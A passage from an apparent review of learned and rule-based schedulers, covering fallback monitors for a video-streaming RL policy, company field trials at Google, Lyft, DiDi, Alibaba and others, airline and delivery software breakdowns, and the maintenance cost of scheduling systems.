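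The novelty detector switches to the fallback only after three unfamiliar readings in a row, so that one strange reading doesn't trigger a switch. Each reading covers a window of recent speeds. Each ensemble drops the two most extreme of its five outputs and triggers a switch when the disagreement among the other three fluctuates too much over five steps, several times in a row. The researchers set the ensembles' thresholds so that all three methods performed equally well when conditions matched the training data.

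The experiments used two datasets measured on mobile networks and four artificial ones. When training and test data came from the same dataset, Pensieve beat the fallback in all six cases. The versions with a monitor came out between the two, doing worse than plain Pensieve because of false alarms. In the 30 combinations where training and test data came from different datasets, Pensieve usually did worse than the fallback and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random.

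All three monitors improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results on the mismatched data. Novelty detection had the best average and the best worst case, and the value ensemble had the highest single result. The agent ensemble did so badly in some cases that its average fell below that of random choices. Rotman and colleagues suspect that its five policies had learned different but equally good strategies and so disagreed even on familiar data. The threshold then had to be so high that the monitor missed real problems. Novelty detection was also the fastest to train, taking less than eight seconds compared with about eight hours for each policy in the agent ensemble.

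The invented depot from the theory section shows the tradeoff between false alarms and missed alarms. The network costs $80 on an ordinary day and $300 on a rush day, while the rule costs $100 and $200. One day in ten is a rush day.

| Rush days detected | False alarms on ordinary days | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | $92.00 |
| 80% | 20% | $97.60 |
| 80% | 50% | $103.00 |

In the last case, the depot would do better to drop the monitor and run the network every day, at an average of $102.

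Late switching is harder to evaluate from the streaming experiments, because the conditions in each test were unfamiliar from the start and didn't change halfway through. A viewer gets some seconds of poor video while the system waits for three readings. In the autoscaling benchmark, decisions are made every 15 seconds, so the third reading would come 30 seconds after the first. The built-in rule would already have dealt with the jump in traffic by then. On the Flatland railway, switching after a deadlock would be too late, because no fallback could undo it.

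The signals also miss some kinds of change. All three depend on what the policy observes, so none of them will change if a factory manager starts to care about due dates instead of makespan. A new constraint such as curing time may show up only indirectly, after the schedule has begun to go wrong.

The fallback has to work in the new conditions. In the module factory, for example, switching to a first-in, first-out rule that ignored curing times wouldn't have solved the problem. A fallback also starts from whatever state the network left, such as a backlog of large jobs that Decima kept delaying. Tests therefore have to cover the handover as well as each policy separately. Someone also has to decide when the network may take control again, which Rotman and colleagues don't cover.

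### Attacking the rules as well

None of these studies tested a hand-written rule as aggressively as it tested a network. Schmidl and colleagues ran dispatching rules only on the jobs in their original order, and the 2.3% gap for farthest insertion comes from unaltered maps. Comparing the worst case that a search can find for a network with the average case for a rule is biased against the network.

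Mathematicians have constructed adversarial instances for simple scheduling rules for decades. For example, a set of three jobs can make list scheduling take 50% longer than necessary on two machines, and Graham's bound proves that this is the worst possible result on two machines. When a rule has no such bound, testers have to search for its bad cases, as they do for a neural network.

Gradient attacks don't work on most rules, because a rule's choice usually stays the same under small changes to the input and then flips suddenly. A tester can still try many altered problems and keep the one on which the rule does worst, as in the example of the van on a straight road. Geisler and colleagues recommend searches without gradients for any solver of this kind. A fair comparison would need a separate search for each method, because a problem that one method handles badly may be easy for another.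 Each search would allow the same changes and the same number of trials, and the tester would then compare the worst gaps.

Some of the differences don't depend on such a test. If a rule scores each job by its duration, the order of the list doesn't affect its choice, except when jobs tie. A rule that starts only jobs that fit will wait when the cluster is full. Anyone can confirm this by reading the rules. This transparency also makes rules easy to exploit. If a cluster always runs the job with the shortest declared running time first, a user can jump the queue by understating a job's running time.

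## Field trials and systems in daily use

Several large companies use schedulers produced by machine learning or evolutionary search to make decisions about real vehicles, stock and machines. Results from daily use reflect the delays, missing data and human habits that simulators leave out. But these results usually come from the company that built the system, which also chooses what to measure and publish.

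### Google's Borg rule

Borg is the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept more jobs even if half its processors are free, so the free processors are stranded. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, published a formula that Borg uses to rank the machines for each job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the job's required processor capacity divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and m is the same ratio for memory. Borg gives priority to the machine with the highest score, although its choice also depends on other objectives. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory.

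| Machine | Free before the job | c | m | Score | Free after the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 cores, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 | 2 cores, 8 GB |
| B | 8 cores, 10 GB | 0.25 | 0.8 | −4.56 | 6 cores, 2 GB |
| C | 2 cores, 8 GB | 1 | 1 | −4.00 | nothing |
| D | 20 cores, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.20 | 18 cores, 72 GB |

The sum m/c + c/m is smallest when c and m are equal, so the formula favours machines on which the job takes the same share of both resources. A second identical job would still fit on machine A but not on machine B, where six cores would probably stay idle. The terms c and m favour machines with plenty of room, so D scores highest.

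A system called AlphaEvolve found the formula by editing the code of the rule that Borg was already using. Language models propose changes to a program, and an evaluator runs and scores each new version. The best versions go into later prompts to be changed further. For Borg, the evaluator was a simulator that used past snapshots of Google's workloads and capacity. Google then tested the new formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, found that it beat the old rule, and deployed it across the whole fleet.

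Borg first finds the available machines that can run the job, and the formula ranks only those. A bad score can therefore waste capacity, but it can't put a job on a machine that is too small.

After the rollout, Google measured that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources. Novikov and colleagues don't state how long the measurements lasted or how uncertain the figure is. They write that Google chose this approach over deep RL because it performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. However, their account of the Borg work doesn't include a score for the RL approach or a description of the network, so nobody outside Google can check how much better the rule performed or how well the network had been tuned.

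A short formula can also be specialised to particular workloads. In the example, machine C would have held the first job exactly, but the formula ranks C third. If the next job needs 20 cores and 80 GB, it fits only on machine D, and only if the first job went elsewhere. In a cluster with many very large jobs, favouring roomy machines could make scheduling worse. The test on recent workloads used newer data from the same fleet, so it doesn't show how the formula would perform at another company.

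In 2025, Sim, Renau and Hart tested rules that earlier language-model systems had evolved for bin packing, the task of fitting items into as few containers as possible. Most of these rules generalised poorly across a wide range of benchmark problems, unlike simple established rules. They did not test the Borg formula. Their result suggests that a rule with few terms can still overfit if an automated search has tried thousands of versions on one kind of problem.

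Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) update reported that FM Logistic had used the system to improve its routing by 10.4% over earlier, heavily optimised solutions, saving more than 15,000 km a year. If the percentage refers to distance, the routes originally totalled about 145,000 km a year. The update doesn't report how long the comparison ran or whether orders have changed since the new method came into use.

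### Matching drivers and riders

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) shows why a ride-hailing company can waste time by sending each rider the nearest free driver. For example, driver A might be 3 minutes from rider 1 and 10 from rider 2, while driver B is 2 minutes from rider 1 and 5 from rider 2. If rider 1 asks first and gets driver B, the two pickups take 12 minutes in total. If the app waits for both requests, it can send A to rider 1 and B to rider 2, which takes 8 minutes in total. Lyft therefore collects requests for a few seconds, gives every possible driver-rider pair a weight, and uses a conventional optimiser to find the set of matches with the largest total weight.

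Since 2021, Lyft has used RL to set these weights:

weight = r + (1 − p)(γ^d V(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the expected fare, and p is the probability of a cancellation. V(s) is what a driver at the current place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours, and V(s′) is the same estimate for the destination. The factor γ^d discounts earnings after the trip according to the trip's length, d.

Suppose a driver's current location is worth $40. If we ignore cancellations and discounting, a $20 trip to a suburb worth $20 has a weight of 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. A $15 trip to a city centre worth $45 has a weight of 15 + 45 − 40 = 20, so the optimiser favours it despite the lower fare.

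After a match, the program moves V(s) a small step towards r + γ^d V(s′). With a step of 10%, the trip to the city centre raises the value of the driver's current location from $40 to $42. If drivers sit idle at a location, its value falls. The updates continue while the system runs, so it has no fixed training distribution. On New Year's Eve in Miami, when drivers were scarce, the values rose above the previous week's, and the difference disappeared a few days later.

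Lyft began the project in early 2020, as the pandemic upset its usual patterns of supply and demand. It tested the new weights against its existing matching algorithm for a month in 2021. Lyft switched the new algorithm on and off for everyone in a region, because giving it to only half of the users would have biased the comparison, as both groups would have shared the same drivers. It reversed the schedule in the second week so that both algorithms ran at the same times of the week. The effects took two to three hours to settle, so each period had to last more than four hours. Lyft discarded data from around each switch.

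Under the new algorithm, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. All but one of the paper's 18 authors worked or had previously worked at Lyft.

The trial compared an algorithm that considers future earnings with one that mostly doesn't, so it can't show how much of the gain came from real-time learning, or whether a hand-written estimate of each area's value would have done nearly as well. Testing the same algorithm with its values frozen would have helped to isolate the effect of real-time learning.

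DiDi, a ride-hailing company based in China, uses a similar method. Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, describe a table with one value for each location, which the program updates as requests arrive. Their update also allows for the chance that the trip never happens:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[p_c(r + γV(s′)) + (1 − p_c)γV(s) − V(s)]

Here α is the step size and p_c is the estimated probability that the driver and rider complete the trip. The program sets r to a running average of recent fares in each area, so that a brief promotion doesn't distort the values. It also excludes matches that are likely to be cancelled and adjusts the cut-off according to recent results.

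DiDi tested its dispatch algorithm in several cities and found that drivers' total income rose by more than 1.3%. After making the algorithm its main dispatch method in a large international market, DiDi estimated that major performance measures improved by up to 5.3%. The 1.3% figure is better evidence, because the algorithm was running everywhere in the international market and the 5.3% figure therefore depends on a statistical estimate of what would have happened without it.

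Neither company uses a neural network to calculate these values. Azagirre and colleagues considered deep networks too hard to inspect for such an important part of Lyft's service, so Lyft instead adds up weighted factors for location, time and vehicle type. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues found an earlier network-based method difficult to run at DiDi's rate of requests. The two decisions aren't fully independent, because Zhiwei Qin co-wrote both papers. Still, the ride-hailing results support RL more than large networks. In both systems, a conventional optimiser makes the final match.

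### Restocking Alibaba's warehouses

Alibaba uses a neural network to decide how much stock to order for its Tmall shopping platform. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, describe a system that combines the network with the base-stock rule. Three of the authors, Xie, Ma and Xin, also wrote the theory of inventory policies discussed earlier. The order is

order = max(target − total stock, 0)

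where total stock includes deliveries on the way. The target is a weighted sum of past and forecast demand over short and long periods, plus a constant. The network supplies the weights. Xie and colleagues point out that this doesn't limit what the network can represent, since it could learn to cancel out the formula. But an untrained network that starts from the formula is less likely to place a large order when the warehouse is already full.

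In an offline test, Alibaba trained the network with and without this structure on sales histories from July to September 2024, then tested both versions on histories from February to April 2025. Without the structure, the share of days that products were out of stock was 10.1 percentage points higher, and turnover time (average stock divided by average daily sales) was 6.1 days longer. Both versions used the same training algorithm, DDPG, and had ten rounds of tuning. The published results don't include a plain base-stock rule or a test on histories from the training months, so they don't show how much the later dates hurt either version's performance.

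Alibaba first tried the system in July 2024 on 10% of its imported products. Compared with changes in the other 90%, the share of days that ended out of stock fell by 0.83% and turnover time fell by 9.53 days. However, the company had picked these products because they had serious stock problems. Some would probably have improved anyway, since products chosen during an unusually bad spell tend to return to their normal level, and comparing them with ordinary products doesn't remove this effect.

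In a larger test in April 2025, Alibaba introduced the network for all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. It compared the real results with a simulation of its previous systems under the same delivery delays. Turnover time was one day shorter for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no clear change in how often products ran out. The reduction for domestic products ranged from 4.04 days for the fastest sellers to 0.64 days for the slowest. Alibaba estimates that it now holds 350 million yuan less stock, which saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in financing costs.

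These estimates are more believable than those from the pilot because they cover most products, but they depend on the simulator. If the simulator made the old systems look slower than they were, the difference would count as a benefit of the network. Some of the old systems also used RL, while others forecast demand and then calculated an order with standard optimisation, so the comparison isn't between a network and a simple rule. Xie and colleagues attribute part of the larger domestic gain to a cruder previous method.

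In July and August 2025, average turnover time for imported products was 20% shorter than in the same months of 2024. Alibaba retrained the network during this period without an obvious loss of performance. The company chose those months because they had no major promotions, which makes the two years easier to compare but leaves out the conditions when demand changes most. By October 2025, the network was managing every combination of product and warehouse that Alibaba controls, more than one million in total.

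Xie and colleagues, citing a review by Gijsbrechts and others, note that deep RL has a mixed record in inventory management. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the inventory evidence it covers came only from benchmarks before DeepStock. Alibaba's result adds important evidence, but the version that succeeded has a classical ordering rule built in.

Amazon has published less evidence about the effects of its warehouse models. *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) describes four network designs trained on the movements of hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots and evaluates how well they predict what the fleet will do. Accurate predictions could help a planner avoid congestion, but prediction scores don't show whether packages move faster or how the networks compare with existing traffic rules.

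### Generators on drilling rigs

A drilling rig runs several generators and wastes fuel if too many are on. If too few are on, drilling may have to stop while another one starts. In 2022, the drilling company Patterson-UTI introduced a rule-based system that recommended shutting down a generator when power demand fell. The rule used only recent readings and sometimes turned off a generator shortly before demand rose again, so many drillers disabled the automatic shutdowns.

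*Novel machine learning agent adds predictive capability to automated generator controls* (Whitfield, 2026) describes the deep Q-network that Patterson-UTI built to replace this rule. The company trained the network on two months of records from each of 104 rigs. At each step, the network recommends adding a generator, removing one or making no change. The driller sees the recommendation on a screen and can dismiss it.

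The company tested the network in 2023 and 2024 on nine rigs that had previously used the rule. As a stress test, it chose rigs whose power demand varied a lot. According to the article in the trade magazine Drilling Contractor, generator shutdowns fell by a median of 2.3 a day and ignored recommendations fell by 5.9 a day. The average number of generators running hardly changed, so the network seems to have timed its recommendations better rather than keeping more generators on.

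The results compare the same rigs before and after the change, so differences in the wells or crews could have contributed. The company also measured the results itself. The article doesn't report fuel savings or, more importantly, how often rigs in the field needed more power than they had available. Patterson-UTI did count such events in simulation, where every trained network beat the rule on at least one of three measures, but only some beat it on all three.

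The old rule was short and readable but still unreliable, and experts had to keep tuning its thresholds. A rule that also considered the current stage of drilling might have avoided some of the bad shutdowns, but the trial didn't include one.

### Three days at a Dutch carrier

In *Talking Trucks*, Pingen, van Ommeren and colleagues (2022) worked with a Dutch container carrier to test a deep Q-network against several other methods, including a very simple rule. On each of three separate days, 8 or 9 trucks had to deliver 37 to 41 container orders to customers within set time windows.

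The researchers' main method was a heuristic in which programs representing the trucks exchange messages. Each program first searches for good daily schedules for its own truck. It then queries the programs competing for some of the same orders to find how each of its options would affect their trucks. Suppose order X is worth 10 to truck 1 and 9 to truck 2, while order Y is worth 8 to truck 1 and 2 to truck 2. If truck 1 takes X, the total value is 10 + 2 = 12. If it takes Y, the total is 8 + 9 = 17, so truck 1 takes Y and leaves X for truck 2.

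The deep Q-network learned from simulated days based on about 250,000 past orders. The simplest serious alternative was a rule that gave each available truck the order with the earliest deadline. The researchers also compared the network with random assignment, the carrier's human planners, and a solver the carrier already used.

The message-passing heuristic scheduled every order for on-time delivery and needed one truck fewer than the other methods on the second day. The human planners were almost as punctual. The earliest-deadline rule led to slightly less lateness overall than the network, but trucks waited less under the network. The solver did not schedule late deliveries, and it left out 17% of the orders on the third day, when many orders had wide time windows that it couldn't use.

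Two features of the trial weaken these results. After each day, Pingen and colleagues discussed the plans with the human planners and used their comments to adjust both the heuristic and the network. They then ran the final versions on the same three days, so both methods may have been fitted to the test data. The human planners' results came from actual operations and could include delays from traffic jams. The researchers calculated the times for the heuristic, the network and the earliest-deadline rule from estimated driving speeds, so a jam on the day could not affect them.

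The methods also had different goals and constraints; for example, the network could accept late orders, but the message-passing heuristic couldn't. Over the three days, years of training data didn't give this network a clear lead in punctuality over a one-line rule. Three days are too few, however, to rank the methods reliably or to test an unusual event such as a closed terminal.

### A large randomised trial in video streaming

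Puffer is a free television streaming site that researchers at Stanford University built for experiments, and no trial in logistics matches its scale. Yan and colleagues published its main results in 2020, after streaming to more than 60,000 users. The site randomly assigned each viewing session to one of several methods for choosing picture quality, and viewers didn't know which.

The methods included Pensieve (the RL policy from the fallback experiments) and a simple buffer-based rule. Pensieve had done well in simulated networks, but neither it nor the other sophisticated methods could easily beat the rule on real connections. The most successful method used a neural network only to predict how long each piece of video would take to send, and a conventional controller chose the quality. The network had learned from Puffer's own traffic. A version that learned from simulated traffic performed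 badly on the site.

The trial also shows that detecting small improvements takes a lot of data. Even with about a year of viewing per method, Yan and colleagues could not have distinguished a 20% reduction in stalling from chance. Video streaming is more forgiving than scheduling trucks or trains, because a poor choice affects a few seconds of one person's video and the next choice can correct it. The Pensieve results are therefore a reason to test learned schedulers in real operations, but they don't show how such a scheduler will perform there.

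### Selective publication and continuous retraining

Companies have little reason to publish a trial that failed. Suppose 20 companies test a scheduler that has no effect, and random variation gives their results a standard deviation of 1%. If only companies that measure a gain above 1% publish, about three will, and their average reported gain will be about 1.5%. DiDi's 1.3% is close to this average, though the gain may still be real. The same caution applies to Google's 0.7%, because companies also choose which new rules to announce.

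Papers on successful systems sometimes mention earlier failures. Azagirre and colleagues write that an early version of Lyft's algorithm overlooked some complications of the marketplace and recommended poor matches in a considerable number of cases, but they give no figures for that version. An operator considering a similar project would want to know how often early versions fail and how long they take to fix, but the published averages cover only the finished system.

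Frequent retraining also limits how much can be learned from these results about unfamiliar conditions. Lyft and DiDi update their values as requests arrive. Alibaba aims to retrain its network every month and a half on the most recent 90 days of data, so the data are up to 90 days old just after retraining and about 45 to 135 days old just before the next. The network's training data are therefore rarely out of date for ordinary demand. However, when an annual sale arrives, the previous one is too old to be in the training data, so the network has to rely on inputs such as planned promotions and forecasts.

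These companies achieved their gains with policies that received new data, so an operator that trains a network once and leaves it alone for a year can't expect the same results. None of the companies reports testing a frozen policy against a rule after conditions changed. Puffer's researchers ran a partial test by comparing a predictor retrained every day with versions several months old. They found no clear advantage for daily retraining, possibly because users' connections changed little over those months.

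## Operational breakdowns of scheduling software and learned models

Field trials rarely include an operation's worst week. Breakdown reports do, but most come from companies and unions with a stake in who gets the blame, and none compares the scheduler with another facing the same events. The reports still help distinguish between causes. An algorithm failure is a bad decision based on correct inputs. An operation can also break down because its data are stale, because changes arrive faster than staff and software can process them, or because it has too few people.

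### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

Southwest had been completing 99.1% of its flights in the fourth quarter of 2022 before a winter storm hit. Between 21 December and 2 January, the airline cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023).

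Southwest's chief operating officer, Watterson (2023), explained to a Senate committee in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* how bad weather left flights without crews. Denver and Chicago Midway are two of the airline's eleven crew bases and account for a quarter of its flight crews. Southwest cancelled almost all its Denver flights from the evening of 21 December to the morning of 23 December, and almost all its Midway flights for a day and a half. Crews usually work three-day sequences of flights. If a Denver crew is due to fly to Dallas on the first day and from Dallas to Nashville on the second, cancelling the first flight leaves the second without a crew, even in perfect weather.

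Southwest used separate programs to repair its aircraft and crew schedules, according to testimony at the same hearing by Murray (2023), president of the pilots' union. The Baker, a program built in-house, reroutes aircraft and passengers after delays and cancellations but takes little account of crews. SkySolver, a crew-optimisation tool from GE Aerospace, then searches for crews, with separate solutions for pilots and flight attendants. During a disruption, its plans could conflict with the Baker's.

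The airline normally cancels flights in batches, well ahead of departure. As the storm moved east, the airline cancelled more and more flights at short notice. Neither Watterson nor Murray counts the crew changes that followed. Each flight needs two pilots, so by the union's slightly lower figure of 16,700 cancellations, up to 33,400 pilot assignments were disrupted, in addition to flight attendants' assignments.

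Watterson said that SkySolver never stopped working. Staff couldn't update the crew records fast enough, and without current records the program couldn't reassign anyone. Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, described the technology as "having to solve problems that were already in the past". As a hypothetical example, if schedulers can process 100 crew changes an hour and 150 arrive, the backlog after six hours is 300, and each new change waits three hours. If the airline then cancels a flight three hours before departure, the resulting crew change reaches the solver only at the scheduled departure time.

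Schedulers therefore went back to matching crews with planes by hand. They also had to find out by phone where crews were. Crews spent hours on hold, which delayed the records further. Meanwhile, between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day were travelling as passengers instead of operating flights, and Southwest flew 517 empty planes to reposition aircraft and crews.

The airline recovered by scheduling fewer flights. Southwest Airlines (2023) reports that it cut daily departures from a holiday peak of about 4,000 to about 1,500 starting on 27 December, and resumed normal operations on 30 December. In the invented example, cutting new changes to 50 an hour would clear the backlog of 300 in six hours. Murray objects that the airline chose which flights to cancel without checking which ones had crews, and so broke up more assignments.

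Overload and stale data clearly played a large part, but it is less clear whether the algorithm was also at fault. The U.S. Senate Commerce Committee's partial transcript of *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023) records Watterson saying that the crew software "had a particular fault" and that a fix would go live the next day. The vendor had added a way to work through a backlog of broken crew schedules, for Southwest and for other airlines. Murray says other airlines used SkySolver during the same storm without trouble. Both accounts can be true if the other airlines never built up such a backlog. The program handled ordinary disruptions but lacked a function for this one, so conventional software can also encounter conditions it was not built for.

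Southwest says it was fully staffed, and Murray agrees that there were enough pilots. The shortages were among crew schedulers and ground crews, who had to take turns outdoors in the extreme cold. The union says the airline had no extra crew schedulers on reserve.

Watterson names poor preparation for winter, such as too little de-icing equipment, as the root cause. Murray blames crew-scheduling processes from the 1990s and the managers who kept them. His best evidence is a breakdown in October 2021, when more de-icing equipment wouldn't have helped. Thunderstorms in Florida led to more than 2,200 cancellations and cost Southwest $75 million. Southwest has since invested more than $1 billion in its operations, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2025), but the amount spent doesn't show how the new software would perform in another such week.

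### Delta Air Lines in July 2024

On 19 July 2024, an error in CrowdStrike's security software shut down Windows computers around the world. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its direct revenue loss at $380 million, according to the company filing reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024). Webster (2024) reported that most other large airlines had nearly recovered four days before Delta did.

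Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, wrote in *An update to Delta customers from CEO Ed Bastian* that the outage had affected a crew-tracking tool, which then couldn't process the "unprecedented number of changes" caused by the shutdown. Delta said that its crews were fully staffed, but that the system for putting them in the right place took the most time and manual work to synchronise with the others. At Southwest, by contrast, the crew software had kept running throughout.

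Many of Delta's backup systems also ran on Windows, so the fault that disabled its main systems could disable them too. Travel Weekly's *Why the CrowdStrike crash hit Delta harder* reports that 60% of the airline's most important applications, including backup systems, depended on Windows, and that staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Without the crew-tracking tool, Delta didn't know where its crews were and couldn't reset its schedule.

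At Delta, therefore, the outage came first, followed by a flood of changes and missing data. None of these accounts suggests that the tool assigned crews badly when it had correct information. Delta had a financial interest in its version of events, since it was seeking at least $500 million in damages from CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Microsoft disputes Delta's explanation for the slow recovery.

Both airlines appear to have relied on conventional software. Murray calls SkySolver an optimisation tool, and Fortune (2024) notes that crew-tracking programs are often among an airline's oldest systems. Axios' *Delta says crew scheduling software linked to cancellation headaches* (2024) explains that such software matches pilots and flight attendants with flights while respecting minimum rest times. None of these sources mentions machine learning or rules it out. If they describe the tools correctly,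 the two breakdowns show that scheduling software can fail even when it contains no neural network.

These breakdowns reveal less about short dispatching rules, because an airline's crew software is a large system of databases and solvers. A rule such as "send the nearest rested crew" could work through the changes faster than a solver, but it still needs accurate data on where crews are and how long they have rested. Southwest's records on 24 December had crews in the wrong places, so both this rule and a learned scheduler would have assigned crews who were somewhere else.

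### Grocery and restaurant deliveries in 2020

Machine-learning models also broke down when the coronavirus pandemic changed how people shopped. The grocery service Instacart sends shoppers to collect customers' orders from stores it doesn't own. It can't reserve stock, so a model estimates the probability that a shopper will find each item in each store.

Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reports that a metric Instacart used to evaluate this model fell from 93% to 61% starting in mid-March and recovered to about 85% by June. Progressive Grocer's *Instacart Has Algorithms for Avocados* gives similar figures for the "found rate", or how often an item is on the shelf where it should be. That rate was usually above 90%, fell to 60% in late March and later recovered to above 90%.

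If these are the same metric, as seems likely, the drop doesn't measure the model's errors alone. Suppose customers order 50 items that the model gives a 90% chance of being in stock and 50 that it gives a 32% chance, and both probabilities are right. Shoppers find 45 of the first group and 16 of the second, so the found rate is 61% even though the model has made no mistake.

Instacart later wrote that the model also became less accurate at predicting availability because it struggled to keep pace with changes in stock. One reason was old data. The model looked back over 30 days, according to the company's technology chief, Mark Schaaf, in Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*. Suppose shoppers used to find flour 90% of the time and the rate suddenly drops to 30%. Three days later, the 30-day average is still 84%, while the three-day average is 30%. The shorter average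 is much noisier, though, because it rests on six attempts instead of 60 if customers order flour twice a day.

Instacart narrowed the window to a week, and in some cases to three days, and ran the model every hour, twice as often as before. Its engineers also retuned the model's settings. Meanwhile, the app began hiding items that were probably out of stock and warning customers about others. These app changes would raise the found rate even if the predictions got no better, so nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the recovery came from repairing the model.

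Instacart also developed adjustable thresholds to use alongside the model. In the simplest version, customers can order an item only if its predicted probability of being in stock is above the threshold. For example, the model might still give flour an 80% chance when the true chance has fallen to 50%. If staff raise the threshold for baking goods from 70% to 85%, flour disappears from the app at once. Sugar disappears too if its prediction is 80%, even if that prediction is right. Instacart accepts this loss of choice in a crisis because the thresholds work immediately, whereas the model needs many new observations to adapt.

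Scheduling suffered too. Schaaf said that the models for predicting demand, estimating capacity and dispatching orders had "all been thrown out of whack" by queues outside stores and changing opening hours. Instacart started recalculating its capacity every two minutes, twice as often as before. Schaaf gives no figures for how much worse the dispatching became. Late deliveries would be poor evidence of it, because they could also have been caused by the 500% rise in orders over a year and the need to recruit hundreds of thousands of new shoppers.

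DoorDash uses a model to predict demand for restaurant deliveries in each region for every half hour. These predictions help the company work out how many drivers it needs, so an underestimate can leave it short of drivers. Cai (2020), in *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19*, reports that the model severely underpredicted demand once restrictions began, because it had learned from earlier years that people eat out more between March and May. This is the clearest algorithm failure among these breakdowns, because the order records were up to date but a seasonal pattern in them no longer held.

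The model adapted to some extent and its predictions recovered, but DoorDash retrained it anyway. Cai and his colleagues expected old data to be harmful, but when they reduced the amount of data from before the pandemic, the predictions stayed about the same or got worse. Extending the training data from eight weeks to a year improved them significantly. This is the opposite of Instacart's repair. One possible reason is that DoorDash's model receives recent demand as an input, so it can respond to a surge even if most of its training examples are old.

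The team also changed the model's target and gave it more useful inputs, such as the day of the week and the time until the next meal. In a three-week test, the new model's predictions fell within DoorDash's target range 95% of the time, compared with 67% for the old model. These results measure the benefit of the whole overhaul. They don't isolate the damage done by the shift, because Cai gives no pre-pandemic figure for the old model, and the new model might have done better than the old one in a normal year too.

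### Why silence about RL schedulers proves little

None of these cases is a known breakdown of an RL scheduler. The closest is an early version of Lyft's algorithm that made poor matches, but Lyft gave no details of any disruption. Even if RL schedulers had no public record of serious breakdowns, that would be only weak evidence that they are reliable.

Public accounts describe fewer failures of learned models than of conventional scheduling software. One reason is that far fewer operations use learned models. Another is that people often step in first, and a bad decision corrected in time may never be reported publicly. DoorDash says its forecasts often need human input because promotions and holidays can change customers' behaviour and some events are too rare to build into a model. On Patterson-UTI's drilling rigs, the driller can dismiss a neural network's advice.

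Companies also seldom have to disclose such failures. The Southwest breakdown is unusually well documented because it stranded two million people and led to a Senate hearing and a federal penalty. Delta told investors about its losses. A company usually has no duty to tell outsiders when a factory scheduler wastes a night shift.

Suppose 20 companies run RL schedulers, each has a 10% chance of a serious breakdown in a given year, and one breakdown in ten becomes public. The chance of a year with no public reports is (1 − 0.1 × 0.1)^20, or about 82%. If every breakdown became public, as one on the scale of Southwest's would, the chance would be 0.9^20, or about 12%.

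## Maintenance: retraining, debugging and changed requirements

Instacart and DoorDash repaired their models while customers kept ordering, by changing data windows, adding inputs and retraining. Any scheduler needs some upkeep, because jobs, machines and laws change. Software engineers use the term "technical debt" for the future work that quick solutions create. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google argued that machine learning creates its own debt on top of that of ordinary code. A trained model mixes its inputs, so a change to one input can alter how the model uses all the others. The model is also usually a small part of the system, most of which handles data, monitoring and configuration. They argued from engineering experience and did not measure the cost of the extra upkeep.

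### Missing cost records

Such measurements are still scarce. Liu and colleagues based their review of learning in scheduling on 148 works. They chose 90 by hand and took 58 from a search of work available by 26 August 2026, so the collection isn't a representative sample. They found no common basis in the field for comparing lifetime costs or long-run performance. Any claim that rules are cheaper to maintain than networks, or the reverse, therefore rests on reasoning and single cases.

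The review identifies four learned systems in regular industrial use. One cut planning time at Lenovo's laptop plants from about six hours to 30 minutes. The chipmaker Micron describes monitoring its system and setting triggers for retraining. Neither company's account gives the system's lifetime cost. An account of a solver-led system at the disk-drive maker Seagate also omits this figure, so the cost of maintaining a solver is just as uncertain.

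Liu and colleagues define a system's lifecycle value as the benefit of its decisions minus the cost of building, running, checking and updating it. Suppose a network and its simulator cost $200,000 to build, and each decision saves $2 compared with a rule. At 480 decisions a day, the rate in a display factory covered by the review, the savings cover the initial cost after about 208 days. If a new constraint makes the network useless after six months, the project loses money. If engineers can reuse the simulator and retrain the network for $20,000, the project breaks even after about 229 days. How often requirements change can therefore matter as much as the saving per decision.

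### A ban on night work

Suppose a factory runs one machine around the clock and has five jobs of 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 hours that can't be interrupted. The jobs take 32 hours in any order, and the factory uses SPT to finish most of them early. A new agreement then bans work between 22:00 and 06:00, and the manager wants the whole batch finished as soon as possible.

An engineer can add one condition to the rule so that a job starts only if it will finish by 22:00. On the first day, the rule then runs the jobs of 3, 5 and 6 hours, which leaves two hours, too little for either remaining job. The 8-hour job runs on the second day and the 10-hour job on the third, so the batch finishes at 16:00 on day three. The edit takes minutes and the schedule is legal, but it wastes most of a day. If the engineer also changes the score to longest first, the machine runs the 10- and 6-hour jobs on the first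 day and the other three on the second, and the batch finishes at 22:00 on day two. With the ban, longest first becomes the better rule, but the engineer would discover this only by testing.

For a solver, the engineer writes the ban as a constraint. Let S_i be the start of job i in hours after midnight on day 0, p_i its length and d_i the day on which it runs:

24d_i + 6 ≤ S_i and S_i + p_i ≤ 24d_i + 22

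The solver now chooses a day for each job as well as a starting time. It finds the two-day schedule and can prove that no shorter one exists, because 32 hours of work fill two 16-hour days exactly. In a real factory, the extra choices may slow the search, so the engineer also has to check that the solver still finds good schedules within its time limit.

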